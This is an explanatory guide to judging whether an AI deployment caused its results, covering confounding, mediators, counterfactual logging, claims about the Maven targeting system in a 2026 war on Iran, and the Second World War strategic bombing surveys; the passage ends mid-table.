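# How to tell whether an AI system caused the results of its deployment

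## What it means to credit an AI system with a result

An organisation that deploys an AI system usually wants to know afterwards whether it worked. This is a causal question, because the answer depends on how much of what followed would have happened anyway. Suppose a company gives its customer-service team an AI assistant in the same month that it loosens its refund policy and hires ten people. If complaints then fall by a third, any of the three changes could have caused some of the drop. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 framework for trials of AI tools, warns that AI use and better performance can occur together without the AI having caused the improvement, for instance because the keenest staff adopted the tool or because the organisation changed other things at the same time. Causal inference is the branch of statistics that deals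 with such problems.

Wars offer many lessons about crediting a system with a result, because armed forces deploy new systems on a huge scale while weather, tactics, the enemy and other weapons all change at once. Commanders, manufacturers and governments also have strong interests in whether a system gets the credit, a pressure that investigators faced when they surveyed the results of strategic bombing after the Second World War.

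### One case, two possible outcomes

Take a single case, such as one customer's request. Let Y stand for how it turns out, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Y(1) is the outcome if the company uses the AI on that request, and Y(0) is the outcome of the same request without the AI. The effect of the AI on the case is the difference between them:

Y(1) − Y(0)

If the AI solves a request that the staff would also have solved, the effect is 1 − 1 = 0, no matter how good the reply is. If the AI solves a request that the staff would have failed to solve, the effect is 1 − 0 = 1. If the AI fails where the staff would have succeeded, the effect is 0 − 1 = −1.

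Each request comes in only once, so when the AI handles it, the company learns Y(1) and never learns Y(0). Here Y(0) is the counterfactual, or what would have happened to the same case without the system. Nobody observes it, so anyone who wants to know the effect has to estimate it. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, describe this as a missing-data problem and call it the "fundamental problem of causal inference", a name that goes back to the statistician Paul Holland in 1986.

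A company can run two AI systems on the same input. In a "shadow" run, a new model and the existing one both answer a live request, but the user sees only the existing model's answer. Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues (2026), in *From More to Better*, recommend the technique for comparing the quality, safety and computing cost of two models. Because the user never reacts to the new model's answer, the company can compare the two outputs but can't observe what outcome the new model would have produced.

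Researchers therefore turn to the average effect over many cases, which they can sometimes estimate:

average effect = average of Y(1) − average of Y(0)

Both averages are taken over the same cases. If 82 of 100 requests would succeed with the AI, and 75 of the same 100 without it, the average effect is 7 percentage points. An average can hide effects on individual cases. *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2020), a textbook, gives the example of a fictional family of twenty people who might each receive a heart transplant. Ten would die with the operation and ten would die without it, so the average effect is zero. Yet the operation would change the outcome for twelve of them, saving six and killing six.

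### Exposure and the comparison group

Y(1) has a definite meaning only if "with the AI" does. The exposure is whether someone used the AI on a given case, when they used it, and which version they used. A radiologist who looks at an AI's reading of a scan before forming an opinion has a different exposure from one who looks at it afterwards. A programmer whose coding assistant received a new model in March has a different exposure in April than in February. If an employer records only that people "had AI", its figures will blend several effects.

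To estimate the counterfactual, an evaluator needs a comparison group of cases that people handled without the AI and that can stand in for what would have happened to the AI's own cases. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, studied an AI agent that answered customers on Taobao, a shopping platform owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. The agent handled only standardised requests, less than a tenth of all chats, and workers handled the rest. Comparing the agent's chats with the rest would mean comparing simple requests with complicated ones. The right comparison group was standardised requests handled by workers who had no AI agent, and the study included such workers.

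The complicated chats were also flawed as a comparison group because workers who had the AI agent gave them more attention, since the agent had taken over some of their routine work. The AI therefore affected chats it never handled. Statisticians call this interference, and where it occurs, cases handled without the AI may no longer show what would have happened if the AI had not been deployed.

### A 24-point gap with no effect behind it

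Automated systems commonly handle routine cases and pass the ones they cannot resolve to people. *Learning When to Automate*, a 2026 paper on queues in service systems, describes this arrangement in customer support, IT helpdesks and fraud screening. It is a sensible way to run a helpdesk, but comparing the system's results with people's results can mislead, because people get the harder cases.

In an invented example, a company receives 200 requests, 100 easy and 100 hard. Easy requests succeed 90% of the time and hard ones 50% of the time, with or without the AI, so the AI has no effect on success. The company sends 80 easy and 20 hard requests to the AI and leaves the other 20 easy and 80 hard ones to unaided staff.

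| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 72 of 80 (90%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 82 of 100 (82%) |
| Unaided staff | 18 of 20 (90%) | 40 of 80 (50%) | 58 of 100 (58%) |
| Gap | 0 points | 0 points | 24 points |

The 24-point gap in the last column comes entirely from the mix of cases, so a manager who looks only at that column will wrongly credit it to the AI. Difficulty is a confounder, a factor that influences both whether the company uses the AI on a case and how the case turns out. If the company had assigned requests by coin toss, hard requests would still have failed more often, but about as many would have been handled with the AI as without it.

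In this example, the gap disappears when the manager compares easy requests with easy ones and hard with hard. For a single overall figure, the manager can weight the two kinds by their share of all 200 requests, which is half each. That gives (90 + 50) / 2 = 70% both with and without the AI.

This works only for confounders that somebody has thought of and recorded. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, a 2026 review of research on AI coding assistants, counted 44 confounders across 15 studies, with a median of one per paper. They included the programmers' experience, their familiarity with AI tools and the complexity of the task. Yet the type of task clearly matters. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports that maintainers accept AI agents' documentation changes more often than their other changes.

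### When the AI gets the hardest cases

Confounding can also make a useful system look harmful. In a changed version of the invented example, the AI does help, raising success from 90% to 95% on easy cases and from 50% to 60% on hard ones. The company now uses it mainly for difficult work, giving it 20 easy and 80 hard requests, and it succeeds on 19 + 48 = 67 of the 100. The staff get 80 easy and 20 hard requests and succeed on 72 + 10 = 82. The AI appears to be 15 points worse than the staff, even though it does better than they do on both kinds of case.

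Medical researchers call this confounding by indication, because the reason for giving a treatment is also a reason to expect a bad outcome. In a hypothetical example from Hernán and Robins, aspirin halves the risk of death over five years, but doctors prescribe it mainly to people at high risk of dying from heart disease. In the raw records, the people on aspirin die 1.5 times as often as the others. A doctor who mistook that figure for aspirin's effect would withhold a drug that halves her patients' risk. A hospital that consults a diagnostic AI only on its most puzzling scans should likewise expect its records to make the AI look worse than it is.

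Real data can contain several layers of such distortion. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project that its maintainers either merge or decline, submitted by five AI coding agents. The exposure of interest was human help, measured by whether a pull request listed a co-author, who in most cases was human. Maintainers merged 53.8% of the pull requests with a co-author and 79.8% of those without, which makes human help look harmful. Much of this gap came from one agent, Codex, which accounted for 64.9% of the pull requests, had a merge rate of about 83% and hardly ever listed a co-author. For four of the five agents, the merge rate was higher with a co-author, by 41.2 percentage points for GitHub Copilot and 33.5 for Devin, though the differences for the other two were small enough to be chance.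 This kind of reversal is known as Simpson's paradox.

It would be tempting to stop there and conclude that human help works. But when Yu and colleagues compared pull requests within the same project, Devin's gap shrank to 1.6 points. Copilot's was still 36.2 points, and fell to 24.4 after an adjustment for the number of commits, the separately saved edits that make up a pull request. Among pull requests with more than one commit it was 4.8 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. (Only 38 of those Copilot pull requests had no co-author, too few to rule out a moderate effect.)

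Adjusting for commits may remove some of the effect that the researchers were looking for. A person who joins in may well add commits, and if so, the extra commits are part of how human help affects the result.

### Adjusting away the effect itself

A mediator is a step through which a system produces its effect. For an AI assistant on a helpdesk, one likely mediator is speed, because the assistant answers sooner and customers who hear back sooner are more often satisfied.

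The table above, with new labels, also shows why mediators need different treatment from confounders. Suppose the numbers stay the same, but "easy" becomes "answered within the hour" and "hard" becomes "answered later". The AI and the staff now receive equally difficult requests, but the AI is faster, so it answers 80 of its 100 within the hour, while the staff answer 20 of theirs. Prompt answers succeed 90% of the time and late ones 50%, whether the AI or the staff give them. The totals are still 82% for the AI and 58% for the staff, but the 24-point gap is now a real effect of the AI, due entirely to its speed. An analyst who compares only answers of equal speed will wrongly conclude that the AI achieved nothing.

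So the same figures support opposite conclusions, and no calculation on them will show which one is right. Deciding requires knowledge of how the work runs. In this case, the company's routing made the AI's cases easier, and the AI made the answers faster. Hernán and Robins conclude more generally that automatic procedures based only on statistical associations cannot be relied on to choose what to adjust for. Timing is a helpful clue, but they warn against relying on it entirely, because the AI may not have influenced a factor measured after it came into use.

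Most systems affect results through more than one path, so adjusting for one path removes only part of the effect. Suppose the AI's answers are also better, which adds 5 points to its success rate at either speed. It now succeeds on 76 + 11 = 87 requests, a true effect of 29 points, but comparing at equal speed gives only 5. Those 5 points correctly measure what the AI contributes apart from its speed, but the effect of deploying it is the full 29.

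Adjusting for a mediator can also enlarge the estimate. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, simulated a population in which education raises the risk of breast cancer through some paths and lowers it through another, because educated women smoke less. The total effect was 2 percentage points, but adjusting for smoking raised the estimate to 13. An AI tool could show the same pattern if it gave staff better information but also led them to check their work less. Adjusting for the amount of checking would then remove the harm from careless work from the estimate but keep the benefit of better information.

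### What a system does on average, and what caused this event

So far the question has been what a system does on average. After an accident or a striking success, people tend to ask a different question, whether the AI caused that particular event. Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, illustrate the distinction with a lawsuit. More than three thousand women sued Pfizer, claiming that its drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court thought the general claim worth considering only for the highest dose, 80 milligrams, and it held that the women in the two test cases had not established that Lipitor caused their diabetes.

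Each question involves a different kind of uncertainty. A hospital deciding whether to buy a diagnostic AI does not know how its future patients will fare, but with suitable data it can estimate their chances with and without the AI. After a patient's death, the hospital knows that its doctors used the AI and that the patient died, but it does not know whether using the AI led to the death.

The answers can differ even when the probabilities are undisputed. Wang, Richardson and Robins give the example of a bet that pays $10,000 for correctly calling a coin toss. You call heads and lose. On average it makes no difference whether people call heads or tails, but calling tails on this toss would have won you $10,000. Software for dispatching ambulances might likewise have no average effect on survival and still have caused one patient's death by sending the crew down a blocked road. If the software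 raises survival from, say, 80% to 85%, most of the survivors in its record would have lived without it.

John Stuart Mill noticed the asymmetry in 1843, when he wrote that the effects of causes are as a rule "far more accessible to our study" than the causes of effects. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) takes this passage as its starting point. A randomised trial, which assigns treatment by chance, can estimate an average effect, but even a perfect trial never reveals both Y(1) and Y(0) for the same person. If the invented family of twenty were twenty million people in the same proportions, a trial of heart transplants among them would find an average effect of about zero, the same as if the operation had never changed anyone's outcome.

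## Stating the claim and deciding what to record

"The AI worked" is too vague to test. It doesn't specify what the AI is being compared with, which product was used, on which cases, or what counts as working, so two people arguing about it may mean different things.

The customer-service team described earlier got an AI assistant, looser refund rules and new colleagues at the same time. Its manager can fill in six parts to turn "the AI worked" into a claim that evidence could contradict, as in this invented example.

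| Part of the claim | An entry that the company can test |
|---|---|
| System and version | The assistant's release 4.1, with no change of model |
| Bundle | Looser refund rules and ten new staff |
| Comparison | The old search tool, with the same rules and the same number of staff |
| Level of result | Share of customers who do not complain within 14 days |
| Cases | Every chat request, including those the assistant passes to staff |
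| Period | 1 March to 30 April |

Changing the comparison can reverse the conclusion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the team resolves 100 requests an hour with the assistant, 85 with the old search tool and 70 with no tool at all. For the price of the assistant, the company could have hired enough people to resolve 110 with the old tool. The assistant's effect is +30 requests an hour compared with no tool, +15 compared with the old tool and −10 compared with hiring more staff. All three figures are correct, and a manager deciding whether to renew the contract needs the last one.

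The company cannot separate the effects of the changes in the bundle just by recording them. To test the claim in the table, it needs some staff who kept using the old search tool while working under the new refund rules and alongside the new colleagues. If every team got all the changes on the same day, the company can test only a claim about the whole bundle.

Naming the system can also be difficult, because one name may cover several pieces of software that change at different times. The US military uses the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir, to combine intelligence from many sources and to identify and prioritise targets. During the 2026 war on Iran, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), Anthropic's Claude supplied a reasoning layer inside Maven, and Anduril's Lattice combined data from sensors. Mikolic-Torreira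 and Probasco (2026) recount in *Beyond Targeting* that the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, in a test that did not go especially well, and had made it central to its targeting by 2022. The claim that Maven works could therefore be false of the 2020 version and true of the later one.

### Three levels of result in the war on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, in a campaign the US military called Operation Epic Fury. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor's Newsweek analysis, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). These target counts are outputs. The direct effect is what the strikes destroyed, such as missiles and the factories that make them. The final outcome is whether the campaign achieved its aim. DefenseScoop reported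 that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, described that aim in March as "eliminating Iran's ability to threaten Americans and our friends".

Commanders credit AI mainly with speed. Cooper said that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads the Air Force's special operations, credited AI with delivering threat intelligence to a cockpit in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. His claim is close to testable because it names a task, a measure and an earlier time for comparison. An evaluator could check the delays against message logs. The Washington Institute adds that this made American crews safer. Testing that claim about a direct effect would require loss rates for comparable flights with and without the tool.

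The strike counts are weaker evidence, even about speed. The Washington Institute says the 13,000 targets were hit in 38 days and O'Connor says a month, so the average was either 342 or 433 a day. By 11 March, the twelfth day, US forces had hit more than 5,500 targets, or about 460 a day. The pace then fell to about 290 a day if the total took 38 days, or 420 if it took a month, with Maven still in use. The number of strikes must also depend on other things, such as the supply of targets, aircraft and bombs.

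A high count is also possible without Maven. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US-led coalition struck 19,898 aimpoints in 30 days, or 663 a day, based on adding up the figures in the U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003). An aimpoint is a single spot that a weapon is meant to hit, and one target can contain several, so the totals for the two wars are not directly comparable. Even so, a count of 13,000 targets in a month is not enough to infer that AI made the campaign faster.

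Accounts of the campaign's direct effect conflict. Cooper told lawmakers that it had degraded the industry behind Iran's drones, missiles and navy by 90%, according to the U.S. Department of War. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran can still produce missiles despite US-Israeli strikes* describes Western intelligence assessments that suggest Iran kept key weapons factories and can replenish its arsenal. The same newspaper's *Only 21% of Iran's missile capacity left, Donald Trump says* reports President Trump's estimate that around 21% of Iran's missile capacity remained. In November, however, Ben Ari (2026) reported on the Israeli news site ynet, citing The Wall Street Journal, that the US believed Iran had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, at least half of its pre-war stock.

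Those two missile figures need not contradict each other. Iran may have built missiles in the meantime, and "capacity" may mean missiles that are ready to launch rather than everything in storage. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* also reports that officials said the exact number was hard to track. A claim about destruction therefore needs a date and a unit as well as a percentage.

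The war was still going on in early December 2026, so its final outcome was not yet known. By August, two diplomatic efforts had brought pauses but no lasting agreement, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). DeCamp's *US Has Bombed Iran's Coast Almost Every Other Day* (2026), published on an antiwar site, cites a New York Times report that fighting in the Strait of Hormuz had reached its highest intensity since the summer. In the second half of November, Iranian forces hit at least 15 commercial ships that the US military was trying to escort. On 4 December, an American F-16 was lost near the strait after "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft, according to PBS News' *F-16 crashed near Strait of Hormuz after 'incorrect targeting'* (2026). On 3 December, President Trump had written that the US was "kicking the hell out of Iran" and praised its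 naval blockade. Central Command's count of 163 ships redirected by the blockade, reported in CBS News' *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz* (2026), is another output.

Critics argue that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory", as Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor. In causal terms, the number of strikes is a mediator between Maven and victory. Even if Maven raised it, that brings victory closer only if the extra strikes destroy things that matter and their loss changes what Iran does. By July, O'Connor reports, Cooper had told the White House that the list of targets was "mostly exhausted". Working through the list faster is worth less once it is nearly empty, unless Maven also finds targets worth adding.

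Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, goes further, arguing that bombing an enemy's homeland has rarely won a war alone, with or without AI. He also argues that haste led to civilian deaths, including those at a school in Minab on the first day. He calculates that, at about 500 targets a day, each would get just under three minutes of scrutiny. But that assumes a single team reviewing targets one at a time. Ten teams working in parallel could have spent nearly half an hour on each, and staff may have vetted many targets before the war.

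The critics are right that strike counts cannot show that Maven succeeded, but the fact that the war is unfinished does not show that it failed. Measuring Maven's effect would require comparing this war with the same war fought without it, and neither Cooper nor the critics estimate how that war would have gone. Arquilla's historical examples, from Korea to Afghanistan, come from wars fought without such software, so they are evidence against bombing as a strategy more than against Maven.

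### Twenty people against two thousand

Another claim about Maven includes a comparison. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reported that the XVIII Airborne Corps had used Maven to match the performance of the "time-critical targeting cell" of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which dealt with targets that might soon move or vanish. The corps did this with roughly 20 people, while the 2003 cell had more than 2,000. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the agency that runs the Maven programme, later went further and said that the 20 had exceeded the older cell's performance, according to *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian deaths in war.

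The figure of 2,000 probably refers to the coalition's whole air operations centre in Saudi Arabia, which had 1,966 staff on 21 March 2003, by the U.S. Air Force's count. If so, most of them were doing other work. The centre directed 41,404 flights in 30 days, including refuelling and transport, and managed about 1,200 airspace control measures a day. Only 156 missions went after time-sensitive targets and another 686 after "dynamic" targets, which were highly mobile or otherwise important, for a total of 842 missions, or about 28 a day.

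The figure of 20 covers the targeting cell but not the developers at 21 or more companies, who improved the software in 90-day cycles. If, to use invented numbers, 200 of the people in the 2003 centre worked on fleeting targets and the 20 in the modern cell relied on 30 others elsewhere, the ratio would be 200 to 50, or 4 to 1, instead of 100 to 1.

The two groups also did different work under different conditions. The 2003 staff were fighting a war, while the corps developed its methods in exercises that ended with live fire at practice targets. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, an American advocacy group, also says the 20-person result came "during recent exercises". The corps mainly directed artillery and missiles, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves call planning air strikes significantly more complex. Only about 43% of the 2003 centre's staff had formal training for that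 kind of centre, whereas the corps rehearsed repeatedly with its own software. Maven also gave the corps easy access to satellite images and replaced a manual approval process with a digital one, and either change could save a lot of labour without any AI.

The meaning of "performance" is also unclear here, since Probasco omits operational details as inappropriate to publish. A small cell could match a larger one's speed by checking less. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list less cross-checking and undue trust in the computer's suggestions among the risks of such systems.

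To make a fair comparison, the Army could give several cells the same exercise, with the same sensor data and equally trained staff. The targets would include decoys and civilian buildings, and the organisers would know the right answer for each. Some cells of 20 people would use Maven. Others, of say 20, 60 and 200 people, would use the previous software with the same digital approval process. The organisers would count everyone whose work a cell relied on, and record how long the cell took, which targets it missed and which it chose wrongly. The size of the cell without Maven that did as well as 20 people with it would give an estimate of the labour saved. The saving might be large, but the published ratio of 100 to 1 does not measure it.

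### What to record from the first day

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, rather than in whether a person or a machine decided. Checking depends on records that staff make at the time. Gaps in the records hampered the assessments of the 1991 Gulf War, and no later analysis can fully make up for them. An organisation that deploys an AI system should keep at least these for each case:

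- whether staff used the system on the case, and at what point in their work
- which version of the model and software they used
- what the system recommended
- what the person thought before seeing the recommendation, and what they decided after it
- whether the system was available, if nobody used it
- how the case turned out, whether or not anyone acted on the recommendation

Staff should also record how difficult each case is before the system processes it, because difficulty is often a confounder. For targeting software, difficulty depends partly on terrain and weather. US officials told Bloomberg that Maven's accuracy can drop below 30% in some conditions, according to The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026).

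Recording a person's judgement before and after the recommendation takes effort, but it helps show what the system changed. In an invented example, a radiologist's first reading is right on 80 of 100 scans, and after seeing the AI's reading she is right on 85. She corrected 9 mistakes and abandoned 4 readings that had been right, so 80 + 9 − 4 = 85. A hospital that stored only her final readings couldn't tell that 76 of the 85 were already right before she saw the AI's answer. The AI may not have caused all of the 5-point gain, since a second look can catch mistakes by itself. Having her re-read some scans without the AI would show how many mistakes a second look catches.

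Cases where people could have used the system but didn't are easy to forget, because the software usually doesn't log them. Suppose two similar clinics each handle 300 cases. The first has a diagnostic tool, and its staff use it on 200 cases and get 170 right (85%). They skip it on the other 100, which tend to be harder, and get 50 right. The second clinic has no tool and gets 210 of 300 right (70%). A manager whose only record of the first clinic is the tool's log will compare 85% with 70% and credit the tool with 15 points. Over all 300 cases, the first clinic got 220 right (73%), so having the tool raised its success rate by only about 3 points.

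Outcomes need to be recorded just as completely, including for cases that were rejected or not flagged. An air force that examines only the places it bombed will learn how many of its chosen targets were wrong, but not how many of the targets it rejected were valid. A hospital that follows up only the patients the AI flagged won't learn how many the AI missed.

### The strikes that nobody could trace

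On the night of 2–3 February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. That month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that machine-learning algorithms from Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-recognition programme, had helped find the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. One of the strikes, in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim, killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The military later accepted that it had killed him unintentionally.

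When Airwars and The Independent asked in 2026 whether AI had caused the error, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described. Jessica Dorsey, a law professor at Utrecht University, told The Independent that this implies the military keeps no record of its targeting assessments. That is an inference from a press statement, and the records may exist somewhere the spokesperson did not look. But Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm, found that these assessments do not cover the technology used to choose the target.

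Without a record of which strikes involved AI, the military can neither credit the AI for the results nor blame it. Suppose that one of 85 strikes killed a civilian and that AI had helped select 40 of the 85 (the 40 is invented). If that strike was among the 40, the rate of civilian deaths is 1 in 40 (2.5%) with AI and zero without it. If it was among the other 45, the rate is zero with AI and 1 in 45 (2.2%) without it. A single death is too little evidence to conclude that AI raised or lowered the rate, but the ambiguity would remain even with a thousand strikes if nobody had recorded which ones involved AI.

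Whitworth said in 2025 that his agency had created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. Such a label would supply part of the exposure record, but it would not show whether an analyst relied on the product or what the analyst would have concluded without it.

### Logging what the system could have shown

Chatbots and recommendation systems usually choose their output partly at random, so a chatbot may give different answers to the same question. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) show in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* how to use this randomness to estimate effects without running a special experiment. For each interaction, the organisation also logs at least one item that the system could have shown but did not, and how probable that item was compared with the one it showed. The paper's term for these records is "logged counterfactual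 exposures".

Suppose a company wants to know whether customers do better when its assistant's reply includes step-by-step instructions. For each request, the log holds the reply the customer saw and one alternative, exactly one of which includes instructions. Given the pair, a weighted coin toss with known odds determined which reply the customer saw. The odds already reflect anything about the customer that made the assistant more likely to give one reply than the other, so the evaluator does not need to have recorded it.

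In this invented log of 200 requests, the assistant tends to give instructions to customers who describe their problem precisely, and those customers succeed more often whatever reply they get. The log records only the odds, not which customers were precise.

| Odds of a reply with instructions | Saw instructions | Saw no instructions |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (100 requests) | 72 of 80 resolved | 16 of 20 resolved |
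| 20% (100 requests) | 10 of 20 resolved | 32 of 80 resolved |
| All requests | 82 of 100 (82%) | 48 of 100 (48%) |

The raw gap is 34 points. The evaluator can correct it by weighting each outcome by one divided by the probability of the reply the customer saw. An outcome that followed a reply with a 20% chance then counts five times, and one that followed a reply with an 80% chance counts 1.25 times. With instructions, that gives 72 × 1.25 + 10 × 5 = 140 successes out of 200, or 70%. Without them, it gives 16 × 5 + 32 × 1.25 = 120 out of 200, or 60%. The effect of instructions is 10 points, the same as the gap within each row.

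The result applies to instructions as this assistant writes them. If its replies with instructions are also longer than those without, the 10 points include any effect of length. The method compares one output with another. To compare the assistant with no assistant, the company would have to withhold the reply at random in some cases and log the probability of doing so. The method would not work for software that always returns the same output for the same input, or for choices that a person makes with unknown probabilities, such as which of Maven's suggested targets to strike.

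The extra logging is fairly cheap. Some model providers will return a reply's probability along with the reply. Generating one alternative for each request doubles the cost of using the model, but a company can do this later and only for a sample of requests. If nobody logged the probabilities, an evaluator can sometimes estimate them by sending the saved request to the same model repeatedly. If 40 of 50 new replies contain instructions, the probability that the original reply would contain them was about 80%. This works only if the company saved the full input and the model version, and the provider still offers that version. Athey and colleagues note that providers have kept many of their older models available for a time, but not all.

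## Measuring results independently: the strategic bombing surveys

An air force can count the bombs it drops, but their results occur in enemy territory. During the Second World War, the Allies judged the results of their strategic bombing (attacks on the industry, transport and cities behind an enemy's armies) from aerial photographs, agents' reports and prisoners' accounts. The production records of German factories were better evidence, but the Allies could read them only after capturing them. The United States set up an inquiry to examine these records before the war ended.

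### Following the armies to the records

Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, founded the United States Strategic Bombing Survey on 3 November 1944, on a directive from President Roosevelt. Civilians led it, with Franklin D'Olier as chairman. Its directors included the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and Paul Nitze, who became a vice-chairman for the study of Japan. Most of the staff were military, with places for 350 officers, 500 enlisted men and 300 civilians. Air University Press' *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987) reprints the survey's summary reports on Germany (1945) and Japan (1946).

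Survey teams followed close behind the front because vital records might otherwise have been lost. Four team members were killed. The teams inspected several hundred factories, cities and areas and questioned thousands of Germans, including nearly all the surviving leaders. They found files in barns, caves, a hen house and coffins. They could not visit targets in Soviet-held territory.

The staff tested one kind of evidence against another. They checked the ball-bearing industry's records by questioning the people who had run it. German statistics showed about 250,000 deaths from air attack between January 1943 and January 1945. The staff compared this figure with the records of individual cities, judged it too low, and estimated that air attacks killed at least 305,000 people over the whole war.

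The surveys overturned several wartime beliefs. Only about 20% of the bombs that American airmen aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point, though airmen had talked before the war of "pickle barrel" accuracy. According to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Aircraft Division Industry Report* (1947), German records put 1944 aircraft production at 39,807, while Allied intelligence had estimated 22,440. The report attributes the error to unreliable informants and misread photographs. Photographs clearly showed wrecked factory roofs, but the machine tools underneath often survived, and workers could dig them out and restart them.

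Hitler encouraged one such mistake. When The New York Times reported that bombing had halved production in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, he ordered officials not to contradict it because he wanted to create that impression. According to production records, the RAF's 1943 attack on the Ruhr's steel industry had cut output there by about 10%.

Britain ran a smaller inquiry, the British Bombing Survey Unit, under the scientist Solly Zuckerman. The Zuckerman Archive's *British Bombing Survey Unit* describes the unit's main task as assessing how the air offensive affected the German war machine, particularly transport, oil and the economy. Harrison and Voth (2025), in *War of attrition*, note that Zuckerman had a stake in the findings, because he had argued during the war for bombing German transport.

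### More bombs, more weapons

Both inquiries had to explain why German war production rose as the bombing grew heavier. The long-range bombers dropped about 54,000 tons on occupied Europe in 1942, 227,000 in 1943 and 1,189,000 in 1944. The main German index of war production tripled between early 1941 and the summer of 1944, and aircraft production rose from 15,596 in 1942 to 39,807 in 1944.

The rise in output alone doesn't show whether the bombing failed, because that depends on how much Germany would have produced without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that output rose from 100 to 300. If it would have reached 330 without the bombing, then the bombing reduced output by 30 points, or 9%. If it would have reached 300 anyway, the bombing had no effect on output, and if it would have reached only 280, the bombing raised it.

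German output was likely to rise regardless of the bombing. Hitler had planned for a short war, so the country was only partly mobilised until the defeat at Moscow, and even later much of its industry ran a single shift. Albert Speer, who became armaments minister in early 1942, removed the worst inefficiencies. The aircraft industry began with at least twice the capacity it was using, and the sharp rise in its output in spring 1944 came from programmes planned six to nine months earlier. Extending the earlier trend would therefore have been a poor way to estimate what Germany could have built.

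Spare capacity also reduced the effect of the bombing, since managers could move work to idle machines. Galbraith recalled in American Heritage's *Bombs Away* that after the RAF's major raids on Hamburg, workers from banks, restaurants and shops became available to the shipyards.

The production figures need caution. Harrison and Voth note that the index promoted Speer's image and concealed the contribution of occupied Europe, while the quality of weapons declined. Aircraft production also grew less by weight than by number. An index also counts an anti-aircraft gun in Berlin the same as a gun at the front. In answers reproduced in EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022), Speer told his questioners that some 30% of the guns Germany made in 1944 were anti-aircraft guns. Without the bombers, Germany could have made other weapons instead, so bombing may have weakened the armies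 at the front even where it left total output unchanged.

### Estimating output that never happened

The American team estimated how much production the city raids had destroyed by studying ten cities and relating the weight of bombs that fell on each to the output it lost. The ten cities received 39,900 tons and lost output equal to 2.71% of Germany's annual production, or about 0.07% per thousand tons. The team extended this result to all the city raids and estimated a loss of 17% for 1944, which at that rate corresponds to about 250,000 tons. Bombs that land on ruins destroy little, but the calculation assumes that a ton of bombs did as much damage late in the campaign as early on.

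The British team compared 21 heavily bombed towns with 14 largely spared ones, month by month from April 1943 to June 1944. Speer's reforms presumably raised output in both groups, so the difference between them should mostly reflect the raids. Output rose in both groups, but the bombed towns lagged 13.7% behind the others. Their war production lagged only 6% behind, which the British team attributed to the Germans' growing skill at shifting the damage onto civilian industry.

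Harrison and Voth compare the two teams' national estimates. Each figure is the production lost to city raids, as a percentage of what Germany would otherwise have produced.

| Period | American: all production | British: all industry | British: war industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 2.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| January–June 1943 | 9.0 (whole year) | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| July–December 1943 | | 10.5 | 6.9 |
| January–June 1944 | 17.0 (whole year) | 5.7 | 2.4 |
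| July–December 1944 | | 9.0 | 2.6 |

The American figure for 1944 is more than twice the British one. Harrison and Voth warn that the British method may understate the loss because a raid on one town could also hurt factories elsewhere that needed its parts. But it could also overstate the national loss if the spared towns took over orders and workers from the bombed ones. The Taobao agent raised the same difficulty because it affected chats it never handled.

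Neither estimate covers the attacks on oil plants and railways. For the campaign as a whole, the British team estimated what every plant in war industry could have produced each quarter, allowed separately for lost territory, and compared the total with actual output. Harrison and Voth divide the result into three periods, with output in January and February 1942 set at 100.

| Period | Bombs on economic targets, tons per quarter | Shortfall in war production, points per quarter |
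|---|---|---|
| April 1941 – March 1943 | 7,000 | 0 |
| April 1943 – June 1944 | 81,000 | 16 |
| July 1944 – March 1945 | 285,000 | 123 |

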